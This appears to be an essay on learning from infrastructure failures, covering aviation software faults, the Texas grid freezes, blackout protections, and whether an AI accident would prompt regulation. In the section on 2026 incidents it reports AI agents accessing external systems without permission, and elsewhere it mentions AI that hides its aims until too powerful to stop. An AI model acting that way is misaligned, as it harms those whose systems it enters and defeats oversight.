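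Airbus announced the problem on 28 November. European regulators ordered airlines to correct it before the next normal flight, and the FAA then did the same. The problem affected about 6,000 aircraft, more than half of the A320 family. Most needed only the previous version of the software, which took two or three hours to install. By 1 December, fewer than 100 aircraft still needed the correction.

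Airbus and its regulators acted within a month of an event that killed nobody, while the MAX kept flying for more than four months after a crash that killed 189 people. The comparison is somewhat unfair to Boeing, which had to write and test new software, while Airbus could restore an older version with a long record. Airbus and its regulators have not always acted so quickly. Before the 1994 crash at Nagoya, no regulator had required the modification that might have prevented it.

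In 2018 the FAA let aircraft fly while it waited for a correction, but in 2025 regulators grounded any aircraft that had not received one. The MAX crashes may have made regulators more cautious, although a correction that takes three hours is also much easier to require than one that takes twenty months.

### Texas writes it down

Texas runs most of its electricity grid separately from the rest of the United States. In early February 2011, cold weather froze instruments, pipes and valves at Texas power stations. The grid operator, ERCOT, had to cut supplies in rotation, and about 3.2 million customers lost power at some point.

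In a report that August, the federal energy regulator and NERC recommended that power station owners insulate and heat exposed equipment and inspect it before each winter. They noted that state officials had recommended much the same after a freeze in December 1989, and that some of the power stations that failed then had failed again in 2011. The advice was voluntary both times. The Texas legislature responded in 2011 by requiring a report on how well utilities had prepared for bad weather, but it didn't set a standard they had to meet.

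A worse freeze came in February 2021. Power stations failed for the same reasons as before, and gas supplies also fell because wells and pipelines froze. Some gas companies had never registered their equipment as essential, so ERCOT's emergency power cuts switched off compressors supplying gas to power stations, and each cut left less fuel for generating electricity.

Shortly before 2 a.m. on 15 February, the Texas grid's frequency fell so low that generators would have begun disconnecting automatically after nine minutes. Operators raised it after 4 minutes and 23 seconds by cutting off more customers. ERCOT's managers later said that a complete collapse could have left Texas without power for weeks. As it was, more than 4.5 million homes and businesses lost power, some for as long as four days. Texas officials counted 246 deaths. BuzzFeed News estimated about 700, with a range of 426 to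 978, by analyzing excess deaths.

Power station owners had some reason to ignore the advice. In Texas they earned money mainly by selling electricity, so paying for insulation gained them nothing in a mild winter. A severe freeze might come once in ten years, and other people suffered most of the harm.

In June 2021 the legislature required operators of power stations, power lines and important gas facilities to prepare them for winter, with fines of up to $1 million a day. The state's gas regulator then proposed letting gas companies exempt themselves by filling in a form and paying $150, but dropped the idea after legislators objected.

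Under the new rules, ERCOT met record winter demand in December 2022, January 2024 and February 2025 without cutting anyone off. These results are encouraging, but none of the cold spells was as long and widespread as the one in 2021. Texas also added a lot of solar power and batteries in those years, so nobody can say how much the insulation helped.

Other states learned little from Texas. In December 2022, frozen equipment contributed to rotating blackouts in the south-eastern United States, including the first ordered by the Tennessee Valley Authority, a federal power company, since its founding in 1933. National standards for preparing power stations for cold weather took effect in April 2023, more than eleven years after the report on the 2011 freeze.

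### Why warnings and lessons get lost

The British sociologist Barry Turner studied 84 official accident reports for *Man-Made Disasters* (1978). He found that disasters usually had a long "incubation period", in which signs of danger built up and no one acted on them. People misread the signs, did not pass them on, or dismissed complaints from outsiders who they assumed did not understand the technology.

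One of his main cases involved automated control. In January 1968 a lorry carrying a 120-tonne transformer was crossing a railway at walking pace at Hixon in Staffordshire. British Rail had recently replaced the crossing's manned gates with automatic barriers. These gave road users 24 seconds' warning of a train, but the lorry needed about a minute to cross. An express hit it, and eleven people died. A notice told drivers of slow vehicles to telephone the signalman first, but neither the crew nor their police escort did so. A little over a year before the accident, the haulage company had written to British Rail after another of its lorries was nearly hit on a similar crossing, and received a dismissive reply.

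The signs of danger that Turner described went unnoticed or were ignored. The American sociologist Diane Vaughan explained how experts can study such a sign closely and still come to accept it. She studied the space shuttle Challenger, which broke apart in January 1986, killing seven people, after rubber seals in a booster failed on a cold morning. Engineers had seen and recorded hot gas damaging the seals on earlier flights, but each time the shuttle came back safely, the damage seemed more acceptable. Vaughan called this the normalisation of deviance. By the night before the launch, engineers who wanted a delay had to prove that flying was unsafe, when managers should have had to prove that it was safe.

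Barkett and colleagues cite a review of 33 studies that found similar processes in oil and gas, nuclear power, aviation, health care and railways. They concede that famous disasters can show how this drift works but not how often it ends badly. Presumably many organisations rightly tolerate a small fault for years.

The political scientist Thomas Birkland argues that even after a disaster has made a danger obvious, there is little time to act. A sudden disaster that seizes public attention, which he calls a "focusing event", gives people who already have a proposal a chance to get it adopted before attention moves elsewhere. In a 2009 article he warned that many "lessons learned" reports are "fantasy documents". Officials write them quickly to show that they are doing something, and nobody checks later whether anyone has learnt the lessons. The American report on the 2011 freeze was more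 thorough than that, but no one in Texas had the job of enforcing it.

Blame can also end an inquiry early. Haunschild and Sullivan point out that once a company has dismissed the pilot or operator who made the last mistake, it tends to assume that the problem has gone too. In University of Colorado Denver's *Business School researcher finds organizations learn more from failure than success* (2010), Desai similarly criticises managers who replace staff after a failure instead of studying it. After the Lion Air crash, Boeing's public statements drew attention to the airline's maintenance and the crew's actions. Both had contributed to the crash, which made it easier to overlook MCAS. The only person to stand trial in the United States over the two crashes was a former Boeing pilot who had dealt with the FAA about training, and a jury acquitted him in 2022.

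This argument against punishing people for mistakes doesn't apply to companies that refuse to correct a known fault. Power station owners in Texas had ignored two sets of recommendations before the state threatened them with fines.

### Where learning has worked

The American system for learning from aviation near misses grew out of a crash near Washington on 1 December 1974. The crew of a TWA jet misunderstood an instruction from air traffic control, descended too early and hit a mountain, killing 92 people. Six weeks earlier, a United Airlines crew had made the same mistake at the same place and narrowly survived. United had warned its own pilots, but there was no system for warning pilots at other airlines.

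In 1976 the FAA and NASA set up a confidential reporting scheme. NASA runs it, so pilots don't have to report their mistakes to the agency that could take away their licences. The FAA usually waives the penalty for an unintentional violation if the pilot reports it promptly. The FAA also required large American airliners to carry a device that warns the crew when the ground is too close. France did not require it on domestic flights, such as the one that crashed near Strasbourg in 1992.

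The nuclear industry learnt in a similar way after Three Mile Island. American utilities realised that another accident at any one plant could close every plant, as the political scientist Joseph Rees described in *Hostages of Each Other* (1994). Within a year they had founded an institute that inspects every plant, shares reports of minor faults and grades the managers. A poor grade raises a plant's insurance premium. Utilities also bought full simulators of their control rooms. Annual emergency shutdowns per reactor fell from about seven in 1980 to fewer than one by the end of the century. Shutdowns were frequent enough to show a clear trend, while meltdowns were too rare to do so.

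In both industries, people reported small failures before a large one happened, and someone outside the company involved studied them. Regulators or insurers could also make it expensive to ignore the findings. Texas had good studies after 1989 and 2011 but no such pressure to act on them until 2021. The FAA had the power to ground the MAX in November 2018 but lacked an independent view of how pilots would react.

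Whoever pays for a correction also has to be able to afford it. Airbus could restore old software in an afternoon, and a warning device costs little compared with an airliner. But keeping enough trained staff to run a city's pumps by hand would cost money every year, and in most years the utility would see no sign that the money had been well spent.

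## Would a serious AI accident lead to change in time?

Airlines and nuclear operators improved partly because accidents and near misses showed them what was wrong. Some writers on AI hope that a bad but survivable accident would likewise persuade governments to restrict AI before a much worse one happens.

### Accidents as warnings

In *AI Survival Stories*, Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne consider how humanity might survive the development of extremely powerful AI. One way is a worldwide ban on research that makes AI more capable. They see three obstacles to a ban: people disagree about how dangerous AI is, governments and companies want the benefits, and anyone who stops alone still faces the risk from rivals who carry on.

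An accident could settle some of the disagreement. It could also help governments coordinate by giving them an obvious thing to ban, such as the particular capability that caused the harm. To have this effect, an accident would have to be:

- large enough to move governments
- small enough to leave them able to act
- clearly caused by AI, and not something that a minor adjustment would have prevented
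- early enough that society could still do without the technology.

Small accidents are likely but rarely persuade anyone, while huge ones are persuasive but unlikely. Let q(s) be the chance that the worst accident to happen in time is of size s, and b(s) the chance that an accident of that size leads to a ban. The overall chance of a ban is then

Σ q(s) × b(s)

Suppose there is a 50 per cent chance that the worst accident kills hundreds of people, and a 5 per cent chance that such an accident leads to a ban. Suppose there is also a 2 per cent chance that it kills hundreds of thousands, with a 60 per cent chance of a ban. The smaller accident adds 2.5 percentage points to the overall chance of a ban, and the larger one adds 1.2. These numbers are invented, but they show why most of the chance of a ban comes from moderate accidents, which are the easiest to explain away.

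The precedents are mixed. Cappelen and colleagues credit the Hindenburg disaster with ending the airship and Three Mile Island with a lasting fall in American reactor building, though aeroplanes were already overtaking airships by 1937, and American utilities had been cancelling reactors for several years before 1979. They also point out that air pollution kills about 7 million people a year and cars kill more than a million, and governments have banned neither cars nor most of the devices that pollute.

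People could give up airships and reactors more easily because they had alternatives. An over-automated society has no substitute for its automated systems. If the accident came after AI had taken over essential services, it might lead to little change even if it convinced everybody of the danger.

On the other hand, protecting infrastructure doesn't require a worldwide ban. A government could order its own water companies to keep the ability to run their systems by hand, whatever other countries did. International rivalry would then be a much smaller obstacle, and a more modest accident might be enough to prompt the change.

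### The case against relying on accidents

Cappelen and colleagues argued that preventing accidents could make a ban less likely, because the public would see less harm. Sterri and Skjelbred (2025), in *Automation and its Discontents*, object that it may be wrong to rely on accidents. Acting on the argument would mean accepting a higher risk of serious harm now for a ban that might never come or might prove unnecessary.

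Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne reply that they do not support causing accidents or allowing them to happen, and only want people to work hard for a ban once one has taken place. This answers the charge, though their argument still implies that safer AI has a political downside. Sterri and Skjelbred give a practical reason not to act on that implication: campaigners who had done nothing to prevent an accident would have little credibility afterwards. Campaigners can try to prevent accidents while also drafting laws in case one happens.

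Sterri and Skjelbred also doubt that the strategy would work. Companies that profit from AI could describe an accident with a few deaths as a technical glitch. The most dangerous AI might give no warning, because it might behave well until it was too powerful to stop. This worry is serious for AI with hidden aims but matters less for ordinary accidents, because a faulty controller doesn't choose when to fail. Its flaw can still lie dormant for months, as the one in Microsoft's email servers did.

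Some advocates of a ban would prefer to use anger about job losses to build support for it. Cappelen and colleagues reply that protests against automation have usually delayed it without stopping it, and that unrest in one country puts little pressure on another.

### Learning without understanding

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who argue in a 2025 book that superintelligent AI would kill everyone, doubt that AI companies can learn from accidents as engineers do. *Will there be warning shots?*, a page on the book's website, compares AI with the Apollo programme. In January 1967 a fire during a launch rehearsal killed the three astronauts of Apollo 1. NASA's engineers understood every component, so they could trace the probable cause to a wire with worn insulation near a leaky coolant line. Pure oxygen and flammable materials in the cabin made the fire worse. Six of the seven later missions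 that attempted a moon landing succeeded.

Nobody can take an AI model apart in this way. Yudkowsky and Soares say that when a model misbehaves, the company retrains it until the behaviour becomes rare, without finding out exactly what went wrong.

This is a good argument against trusting the retrained model, but people can limit a danger before they understand it. Manufacturers began withdrawing thalidomide in 1961, after doctors linked it to birth defects, but scientists did not identify the protein it acts on until 2010. A regulator could forbid AI agents from changing live systems without a second person's approval. This rule could work even if nobody knew why an agent had made a mistake, but only if the second person noticed the mistake.

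Yudkowsky and Soares also expect people to draw the wrong lesson. If a terrorist used AI to make a biological weapon, companies might argue that the world urgently needed better AI to defend itself. Yudkowsky and Soares point out that Covid-19 did not lead to a ban on research that makes viruses more dangerous, even though scientists still debate whether a laboratory leak started the pandemic. After the September 2001 attacks, the United States overthrew the government of Iraq, which had little to do with them, because some officials already wanted to.

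Birkland similarly argued that disasters in general help people who already have a proposal. Yudkowsky and Soares conclude that governments should prepare now instead of waiting for an accident. They therefore disagree with Cappelen and colleagues mostly about how likely a useful warning is.

### Would AI companies heed a warning?

A clear warning achieves little if the people who receive it come to see it as routine. Barkett and colleagues argue that AI companies are prone to the normalisation of deviance that Vaughan described at NASA. Competition makes safety checks look like delays, so staff who urge caution have to prove that a release is dangerous. Each release without a disaster then makes it harder to argue for stricter standards next time. Safety researchers' concerns may not reach the people who decide, and the companies largely write and enforce the policies meant to restrain them.

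Barkett and colleagues add that a large AI failure might be too poorly understood to learn from, or might leave no chance to recover. After the Challenger and 737 MAX disasters, investigators could at least work out what had happened.

They admit that their evidence is consistent with drift but doesn't prove it. When safety researchers resign or a company rewrites its safety policy, standards may be slipping, or the company may be learning under difficult conditions. AI companies also discuss these dangers far more openly than NASA or Boeing did at a comparable stage.

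Barkett and colleagues suggest a way to tell whether a company is learning or drifting, though they have not yet carried it out. Researchers could compare each change in the company's safety policy with the events just before it. If the company is learning, changes should follow new safety findings and keep or strengthen its limits, whereas if it is drifting, they should follow competitors' moves and make the policy more permissive.

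### What followed the incidents of 2026

During 2026, AI agents that companies were testing accessed external computer systems without permission. No deaths are known to have resulted. AI's role was clear, but the harm was small and the companies could treat the faults as correctable, so the incidents met only some of the conditions for an effective warning.

OpenAI changed its practice within weeks. In September it stopped training its most capable models for 11 days, according to ANI's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*. Training resumed on 1 October with internet access barred (The Straits Times, *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul*, 2026). OpenAI also told more than 100 organisations about unauthorised activity by its agents. A pilot review by METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety group, had found further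 weaknesses. OpenAI said it had fixed all those that affected its production safeguards, but the reviewers had not verified this.

This looks like learning by Barkett and colleagues' test, because a safety problem prompted the change and the new limits were stricter. It also fits Sterri and Skjelbred's prediction that a company would treat an incident as a technical fault, correct it and carry on. One episode can't show whether the stricter limits will last once they slow the company down.

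The American government's main response was a voluntary accord, which President Trump and executives of six companies signed on 29 September. According to Mondaq's *Trump’s AI Accord*, each company should have internal controls on its models, a team to check them, an external auditor and a board committee to oversee the results. The accord has no legal force or penalties, and no agency supervises it.

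On 3 December the White House announced target dates (CNA, *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday*, 2026). The companies are to hire their auditors by the end of the month, and the board committees are to meet by 31 January 2027. The dates make it easier to see whether the companies keep their word. But the accord does not say what an auditor must test, and each company will choose its own auditor. Barkett and colleagues recommend evaluators who don't depend on the companies they evaluate for money or access.

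A new federal task force also has 120 days from its creation on 4 October to report on the risks and opportunities of AI, according to Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026). The report is therefore due in early February.

Congress had produced proposals but no binding rule by early December. In September, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026) reported that none of the eleven bills had reached the House floor. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares three later proposals that would each create a regulator and let the government block dangerous models. It rates a draft called the SAFE AI Act as the strongest because it would put government evaluators inside AI companies. The draft's emergency powers would apply almost immediately, but most other measures would take 18 months.

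If Congress passed the draft in January 2027, those measures would start in July 2028, about two years after the first incident OpenAI disclosed. That would be far quicker than the national response to the 2011 Texas freeze, but AI is changing much faster than power stations.

A bill can also fail to cover the event that prompted it. Two members of Congress introduced the AI Kill Switch Act two days after that first disclosure. It would let the government order a company to shut down an AI system after certain incidents. Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) points out that the bill excludes incidents during structured testing and covers only systems that a company offers to others. The breach began in a test and involved an unreleased model, so the bill might not have applied to it.

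Most investigations in Congress were also still being planned. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that Democrats, who take control of both houses in January, intend to examine how AI companies disclose safety incidents. A new cross-party group in the House plans to assess why AI systems malfunction.

Some binding rules predate the 2026 incidents. A 2025 California law requires large AI developers to publish safety plans and report serious incidents to the state, and the European Union's 2024 AI Act requires incident reports from the makers of the most capable general-purpose models. These laws are evidence that governments can act without waiting for an accident, but they don't show that accidents lead to action. In AP's *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI’s worst harms* (2026), an advocate of mandatory audits said that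 several states have begun passing AI laws aggressively, which could put pressure on Congress. AP also found no clear consensus in Congress on what a federal law should contain, and Trump has resisted anything that might hinder the industry.

Public concern had grown even though nobody had died. In one exit poll from the November elections, 56 per cent of voters called AI and data centres a crucial or major factor in their choice, according to Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026). Voters also passed more than 40 local or state measures to restrict data centres. Many voters may have been thinking about electricity bills or land, so the poll doesn't show how many wanted tighter control of AI agents.

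### If many people died

Deaths would probably bring a stronger response than the incidents of 2026 did. Bereaved families can sue and campaign, and politicians find it harder to leave the matter to the companies. But one disaster may not be enough, since regulators grounded the 737 MAX only after its second crash.

AI's responsibility could also be harder to establish. OpenAI ran the tests in which its agents misbehaved, so it could examine its own records. After a blackout, a grid operator, its software supplier and an AI company might each blame the others, as the companies involved in the November 2026 ground stop did. If most of the deaths appeared only in statistical estimates months later, as in Puerto Rico, few people might attribute them to AI.

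The response would also disrupt the public more. OpenAI could stop training its models for 11 days without cutting off anyone's electricity or water, but a grid operator that depended on AI could stop using it that long, even after a fatal failure, only if its staff could run the grid without it.

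## Which protections keep failures small?

Staff who can run a power grid without AI are one protection against a long failure. Engineers can also limit how far a fault spreads or how long the repair takes. All of these protections cost money, even in years when nothing goes wrong, and some can make an accident worse.

### Cutting off some customers to save the rest

When a large power station fails, the remaining generators slow down and the grid's frequency drops. If it drops too far, they disconnect to avoid damage and the whole grid loses power. Relays at substations can prevent this by automatically cutting off some customers. The normal frequency in Texas is 60 hertz. The relays cut off about 5 per cent of demand at 59.3 hertz, roughly another 10 per cent at 58.9, and roughly 10 per cent more at 58.5.

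A grid can also break into islands that run separately. On 4 November 2006, a German operator switched off a line across the river Ems so a cruise ship could pass safely underneath. Other lines overloaded, and the European grid split into three. The western part was short of power, so relays there cut off more than 15 million households. Everyone else kept their supply, and engineers rejoined the three parts in 38 minutes.

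An island, a part of the grid cut off from the rest, keeps running only if its generation and demand roughly match, or if relays can make them match in time. Spain and Portugal lost power in 2025 even though relays were disconnecting customers. A relay can also worsen a shortage by disconnecting a street whose solar panels were supplying power to the grid.

Permanently separating regional power grids is expensive. Suppose two regions each need 1,000 megawatts in reserve in case their largest power station fails. While linked, they can share one reserve, because both stations will rarely fail at once. If they separate for good, they need 2,000 megawatts between them. Keeping the links and planning where to cut them in an emergency is usually cheaper.

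Trading halts work on a similar principle. After the flash crash of 2010, American regulators introduced five-minute pauses for any share whose price moves too far too fast. Nearly 1,300 of these pauses occurred on 24 August 2015, and traders struggled to price funds whose holdings had stopped trading. China dropped its market-wide halt in January 2016 after four trading days, partly because investors seemed to be rushing to sell before a halt began.

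### Services that can't stop

If a system has a safe state, switching to it when something goes wrong is an easy form of protection. *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (Knight and Leveson, 1986) describes a railway control system around Gothenburg, Sweden, that ran two programs side by side and turned the signals red if they disagreed. The Airbus A310 also used two programs to control its wing flaps. If their outputs differed by too much, the system disconnected, and the crew could still land using back-up procedures.

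Electricity, water and ventilators can't be stopped safely the way a train can at a red signal, but engineers can plan for a reduced service. *Cyber-Physical Resilience*, a report by the American president's science advisers (PCAST), recommends setting a minimum level of delivery for essential services. A water utility might, for example, commit to keeping enough pressure for drinking and firefighting even if its computers fail.

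A state that is safe for one part of a system can also endanger the whole, as when the data centres in Virginia switched to their own power. The remedy is ride-through, which means staying connected during a brief disturbance. This protects the grid, but the data centre's owner has to pay for equipment that can tolerate the disturbance.

### Releasing updates in stages

If CrowdStrike had sent its faulty file to 1 per cent of its customers first and stopped when computers crashed, about 85,000 computers would have failed instead of 8.5 million. The company has since begun releasing such files in stages.

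An update can pass a trial without failures and still have a rare fault. If n computers run the update without a failure, the true failure rate could still be as high as about 3/n (with 95 per cent confidence), so a trial on 1,000 computers can't rule out a fault that affects one in 350. The trial also has to include the conditions that trigger the fault, and Microsoft's gradual release of its email fix didn't include them.

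Automatic reversal helps if a device keeps the old version and returns to it when the new one fails to start. But part of the device must still work, and many of the computers CrowdStrike disabled crashed too early to receive a correction reliably. Staging also delays updates, so if attackers are already exploiting a flaw, the customers who get the fix last stay exposed while the trial runs.

### Do separately written programs fail separately?

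Staging doesn't help with a flaw that is already in every copy. One proposed remedy is to have several teams write the same program independently, run all the versions together and accept the majority's answer. This works best if the versions fail independently, but the 27 programs in Knight and Leveson's experiment did not.

The programmers were students at two universities who were told not to discuss their work. Each program read simulated radar data and decided whether to launch an interceptor at a missile. The researchers accepted a program only after it passed 200 random tests. They then ran a million more tests and compared its answers with those of a separate program they had good reason to trust.

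Six of the programs never failed, and the worst was right on 99 per cent of the cases. Two or more programs failed on the same case 1,255 times. If the failures had been independent, this would have happened about 126 times. Eight programs failed together in two cases.

The shared mistakes were subtle. Four programmers compared the cosines of angles instead of the angles themselves, which can give a different answer in borderline cases because of rounding. More than one forgot that three points lie on a straight line when the angle they form is 180 degrees, not only when it is zero. About half of the faults appeared in more than one program. The programmer with the most experience of such systems, who had worked at NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory, wrote a program that shared several faults with others.

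The average program failed on about 700 cases in a million. Knight and Leveson's counts imply that at least two programs in a random group of three failed together on about 37 in a million, so a majority vote would still have cut failures roughly nineteenfold. If the programs had failed independently, this would have happened in only about one case in a million. An engineer who assumed independence would therefore have underestimated the chance of failure by a factor of more than thirty.

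Knight and Leveson point out that they tested one small program and that the result may not apply to other programs. Some supporters of the method criticised the experiment. In *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*, Knight and Leveson accuse them of describing it inaccurately.

Butler and Finelli explain in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability* that testing can't show whether the most critical software is reliable enough. Suppose engineers need two programs to fail together less than once in a billion hours. Showing this directly would take over a billion hours of testing, or more than a century on 1,000 computers.

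Writing three versions of a program used to cost about three times as much as writing one. Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming* (2026) reports that cheap AI-written code has led people to try writing multiple versions again. But different AI models often make the same mistakes, so the versions they write may not be very diverse.

A back-up that works in a different way is better protection than another program written to the same specification. A mechanical valve that opens at a set pressure isn't affected by a computer's rounding error. Knight and Leveson note that hardware designers look for shared ways of failing and change their designs to remove them, instead of relying on chance. The drawback is that staff have to maintain and understand two kinds of equipment.

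### How back-ups can backfire

Scott Sagan, whose study of nuclear near misses drew on Perrow, argued in *The Problem of Redundancy Problem* (2004) that adding protection can reduce safety. He was writing about proposals to post more guards at American nuclear sites after the attacks of September 2001. He described three ways they could backfire:

- **Common-mode error.** Every extra guard is another person who might turn out to be a traitor and disable the rest.
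- **Social shirking.** Each guard may relax because others are watching.
- **Overcompensation.** Managers who feel safer may take more risks.

If one guard in 1,000 is a traitor, a force of 10 has about a 1 per cent chance of including at least one, and a force of 100 about 10 per cent. Ghaffarzadegan's *How a System Backfires* simulated a simple security force with increasing numbers of guards. The results supported two of Sagan's three mechanisms, including common-mode error. The simulation shows that the argument is coherent, but it doesn't measure how often real organisations have the problem.

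The same reasoning applies to machines, because an extra valve can leak and a spare generator can become an excuse to postpone repairs. But redundancy works well when the parts are simple and kept separate. Twin-engine airliners cross oceans safely because one engine can keep the aircraft flying. Airlines on those routes generally avoid having the same mechanic service both engines during one visit, because the mechanic could repeat a mistake, as one airline's crew did when they forgot the covers on both engines.

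### When preventing small blackouts makes large ones worse

Overcompensation can happen without anyone feeling safer. In the simulations by Carreras, Dobson and colleagues, in which preventing small blackouts made large ones more frequent, the grid worked roughly as follows:

1. Demand for electricity grows slowly and varies at random from day to day.
2. Lines occasionally fail at random. The power they carried moves to other lines, and overloaded lines may fail in turn.
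3. After a blackout, the owners strengthen the lines that were overloaded.

The researchers then added a measure that stopped overloaded lines from failing unless a certain number were overloaded at once. This resembles giving operators better tools for handling minor problems. With fewer small blackouts, the owners strengthened fewer lines while demand kept growing. So when a disturbance was too big for the operators to contain, more lines were already close to their limits.

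Suppose a grid has 90 blackouts of size 1 and one of size 100 in a decade, for a total loss of 190. A measure that prevents nine-tenths of the small blackouts but doubles the number of large ones would leave 9 small and 2 large. The number of blackouts would fall from 91 to 11, but the total loss would rise to 209. If the utility reported only the number of blackouts, the measure would appear to have worked.

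The result holds only if demand keeps using up spare capacity, owners strengthen the grid mainly in response to blackouts, and the measure works on small disturbances but not large ones. The mechanism largely disappears if planners keep a fixed margin however few blackouts there have been. American planners already do this to some extent, because standards require them to prepare for the loss of a component whether or not there has been a blackout. Nobody has shown the effect in a real grid.

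Hines (2008) concludes from the pattern of blackout sizes that engineers should design grids to withstand large failures and not focus narrowly on small ones. This seems right even if the simulation overestimates the danger.

### Drills, fuel and spare transformers

Manual skills fade without practice, but maintaining a reserve of trained people may take little training time. The utility with forty pumping stations needs 42 people to run them by hand and has two. If it trained forty retired employees and contractors for one 40-hour week a year, the training would take 1,600 hours, less than one full-time job. The reserve would be less useful in a regional emergency because the contractors might have promised to help several utilities at once.

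Drills can also do harm. The Chernobyl reactor exploded in 1986 during a test of whether a turbine could briefly power the cooling pumps as it slowed down. A safer drill covers one pump or substation at a time and keeps the automatic system on standby.

Dietterich cites a report that the US Navy adopted the habits of high-reliability organisations on its Aegis cruisers after the Vincennes shot down an airliner. He recommends not using AI where the people around it could not achieve that level of reliability. For a water utility, this might mean keeping an AI controller out of any station that the staff can't run without it.

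Stored supplies give people time, but they deteriorate. Diesel degrades and can grow microbes that clog filters, and water that sits too long in a tank loses its chlorine. Staff have to use and replace both, or the places that rely on these reserves may all fail for the same reason.

Large transformers are harder to stock because many are built for one site and each costs millions of dollars. Sharing spares saves money. Suppose 50 utilities each have a 2 per cent chance of losing a transformer in the time it takes to buy another, and the same spares fit all of them. If the losses are independent, a pool of four spares is enough 99.7 per cent of the time. But a severe solar storm or a design flaw could damage ten transformers at once, leaving six without a replacement.

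In 2012 American engineers moved three specially designed emergency transformers from St Louis to Houston by road and had them working in less than a week. The trial shows that a spare can shorten a repair from more than a year to days, but not that there would be enough lorries, cranes and specialists if dozens of sites needed one.

### Restarting a dead grid

Most large power stations need electricity to start. After a complete grid collapse, operators begin with a few that don't, such as hydroelectric plants or gas turbines with their own batteries or diesel engines. They use these to energise a line to a larger station, then reconnect customers in small blocks so that generation and demand stay in balance. Once several separate sections of the grid are running, operators match their frequency and voltage and join them together.

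Reconnecting people requires care because fridges and heaters that have been off for hours all start at once, so a district can draw much more power than usual. Control rooms and substations also need batteries that last until power returns.

In 2025, engineers restarted the national grids of Spain and Portugal within a day, but they had help from neighbouring countries and their equipment was undamaged. In Texas in February 2021, the freeze that threatened to bring down the grid also impaired the generators needed to restart it. Of the 28 under contract for this purpose, most broke down, lost output or failed to start at some point during the freeze.

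Britain's grid operator must be able, by 31 December 2026, to restore 60 per cent of demand in every region within 24 hours and all demand within five days. A target like this lets a government check whether the operator has prepared enough, provided the tests are realistic.

### What the rules require

In early December 2026 the main rules and proposals stand as follows:

| Measure | Status |
|---|---|
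| American grid reliability standards | Binding, with fines |
| NERC's May 2026 alert on computing loads | Utilities had to reply, but the actions are advice |
| NERC's standards for large computing loads | Proposed |
| Ride-through rules of PJM, an American grid operator | Proposed |
| American and allied guidance on AI in industrial control | Advice |
| EU AI Act's duties for safety components of infrastructure | Law, but not applicable until 2 December 2027 |
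| Carnegie's resilience proposals | Advice |

The binding American standards include rules on cutting off demand automatically, training operators and planning a restart. They apply to grid companies and larger generators, and were not written with customers as large as modern data centres in mind.

NERC issued its most serious type of alert in May 2026, after cases in which more than 1,000 megawatts of computing load left the grid within seconds, according to Cuthrell's *NERC Warns AI Data Centers Threaten Grid Reliability* (2026). The recommended actions include better models of how data centres behave, ride-through studies and high-resolution recording of faults, according to Data Center Frontier's *Why NERC Now Sees AI Data Centers as Grid Actors*. Companies on NERC's register had to report back by 3 August, but they only had to consider the actions, not take them.

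On 16 July the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC) told NERC to file mandatory standards (Patel, 2026, *FERC Orders Mandatory NERC Reliability Standards*). The version the industry approved in October would apply to computing sites of 50 megawatts or more that connect at 100 kilovolts or above (Walton, 2026, *Reliability standards for AI data centers, crypto miners move closer to adoption*). Smaller sites with identical equipment could fall outside the rule and still disconnect together.

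Patel (2026) reports in *NERC, PJM Advance Computational Load Reliability Requirements* that NERC and PJM each sent FERC a proposal in November. PJM, which runs the grid in Virginia and much of the Midwest and East Coast, asked for ride-through rules to prevent a repeat of an incident on 22 July, according to The Vanguard USA's *PJM Files Fast Energization Plan for Large Loads at FERC* (2026).

The December 2025 guidance on AI in industrial control warns against letting language models make safety decisions. It also recommends that operators keep people in the loop and include a way for systems to fail safely, but it is not legally binding on American utilities.

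The EU AI Act goes further on paper. It treats AI as high-risk if it serves as a safety component in road traffic, critical digital infrastructure or the supply of water, gas, heating or electricity. Suppliers will have to manage risks, keep records, test for accuracy and robustness, and design the system so that people can oversee it. Operators will have to assign trained people to oversee it. These duties were due to start in August 2026, but an amending law postponed them to December 2027.

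It is also unclear how much the Act covers. Its introduction describes safety components of infrastructure as systems that protect the infrastructure but aren't needed for it to function. On that reading, the Act might cover an AI that monitors water pressure for danger but not one that runs the pumps. The definition in the main text is broader, so courts or regulators may have to decide what the Act covers.

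Reed and colleagues note that regulators mostly rely on testing and certifying AI that controls physical processes before it is used. They also point out that a developer may know how its model fails but not where a utility will install it, while the utility knows its pumps but may never hear about the model's weaknesses. Certification before use also provides little information about a model once the supplier updates it.

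RAND Europe's *AI monitoring and threat modelling in the UK’s critical national infrastructure* says there is no widely adopted method for assessing how AI affects the resilience of infrastructure. RAND Europe is developing indicators with the UK's AI Security Institute, using evidence from energy and water companies.

### Who pays for slack?

Suppose a utility could prevent one disaster every forty years by spending $5 million a year on staff and spares. If the disaster would cost society $1 billion, the expected benefit is $25 million a year, so the spending is well worth it. But if the utility would lose only $100 million in sales and repairs, its own expected benefit is $2.5 million a year, so it would save money by not spending the $5 million.

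A government can close that gap by making the utility liable for more of the harm, requiring the spending, or paying for the protection itself. If a regulator lets the utility recover the cost, customers pay through their bills. That is reasonable when everyone uses the protection, but less so when one large customer creates the need for it.

FERC has asked six regional grid operators for rules that would stop other customers from paying for upgrades that a large new user requires. All six have filed proposals, and Holland & Knight's *RTOs/ISOs Answer FERC's Large-Load Orders* (2026) reports that the proposals differ on costs and on when a large user must cut its demand.

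An owner can also provide slack by agreeing to lose power first. PJM wanted large new users to bring extra power or face disconnection before others in an emergency. FERC rejected that part of the plan in October because states decide whom to cut off first, according to Fox 32 Chicago's *Feds reject parts of plan aimed at protecting Chicago electricity customers*. Commissioner David Rosner said that data centres without a critical function should lose power before ordinary customers, but he left the rules to the states. Until the states write them, a data centre training an AI model may keep its power while nearby homes lose theirs.

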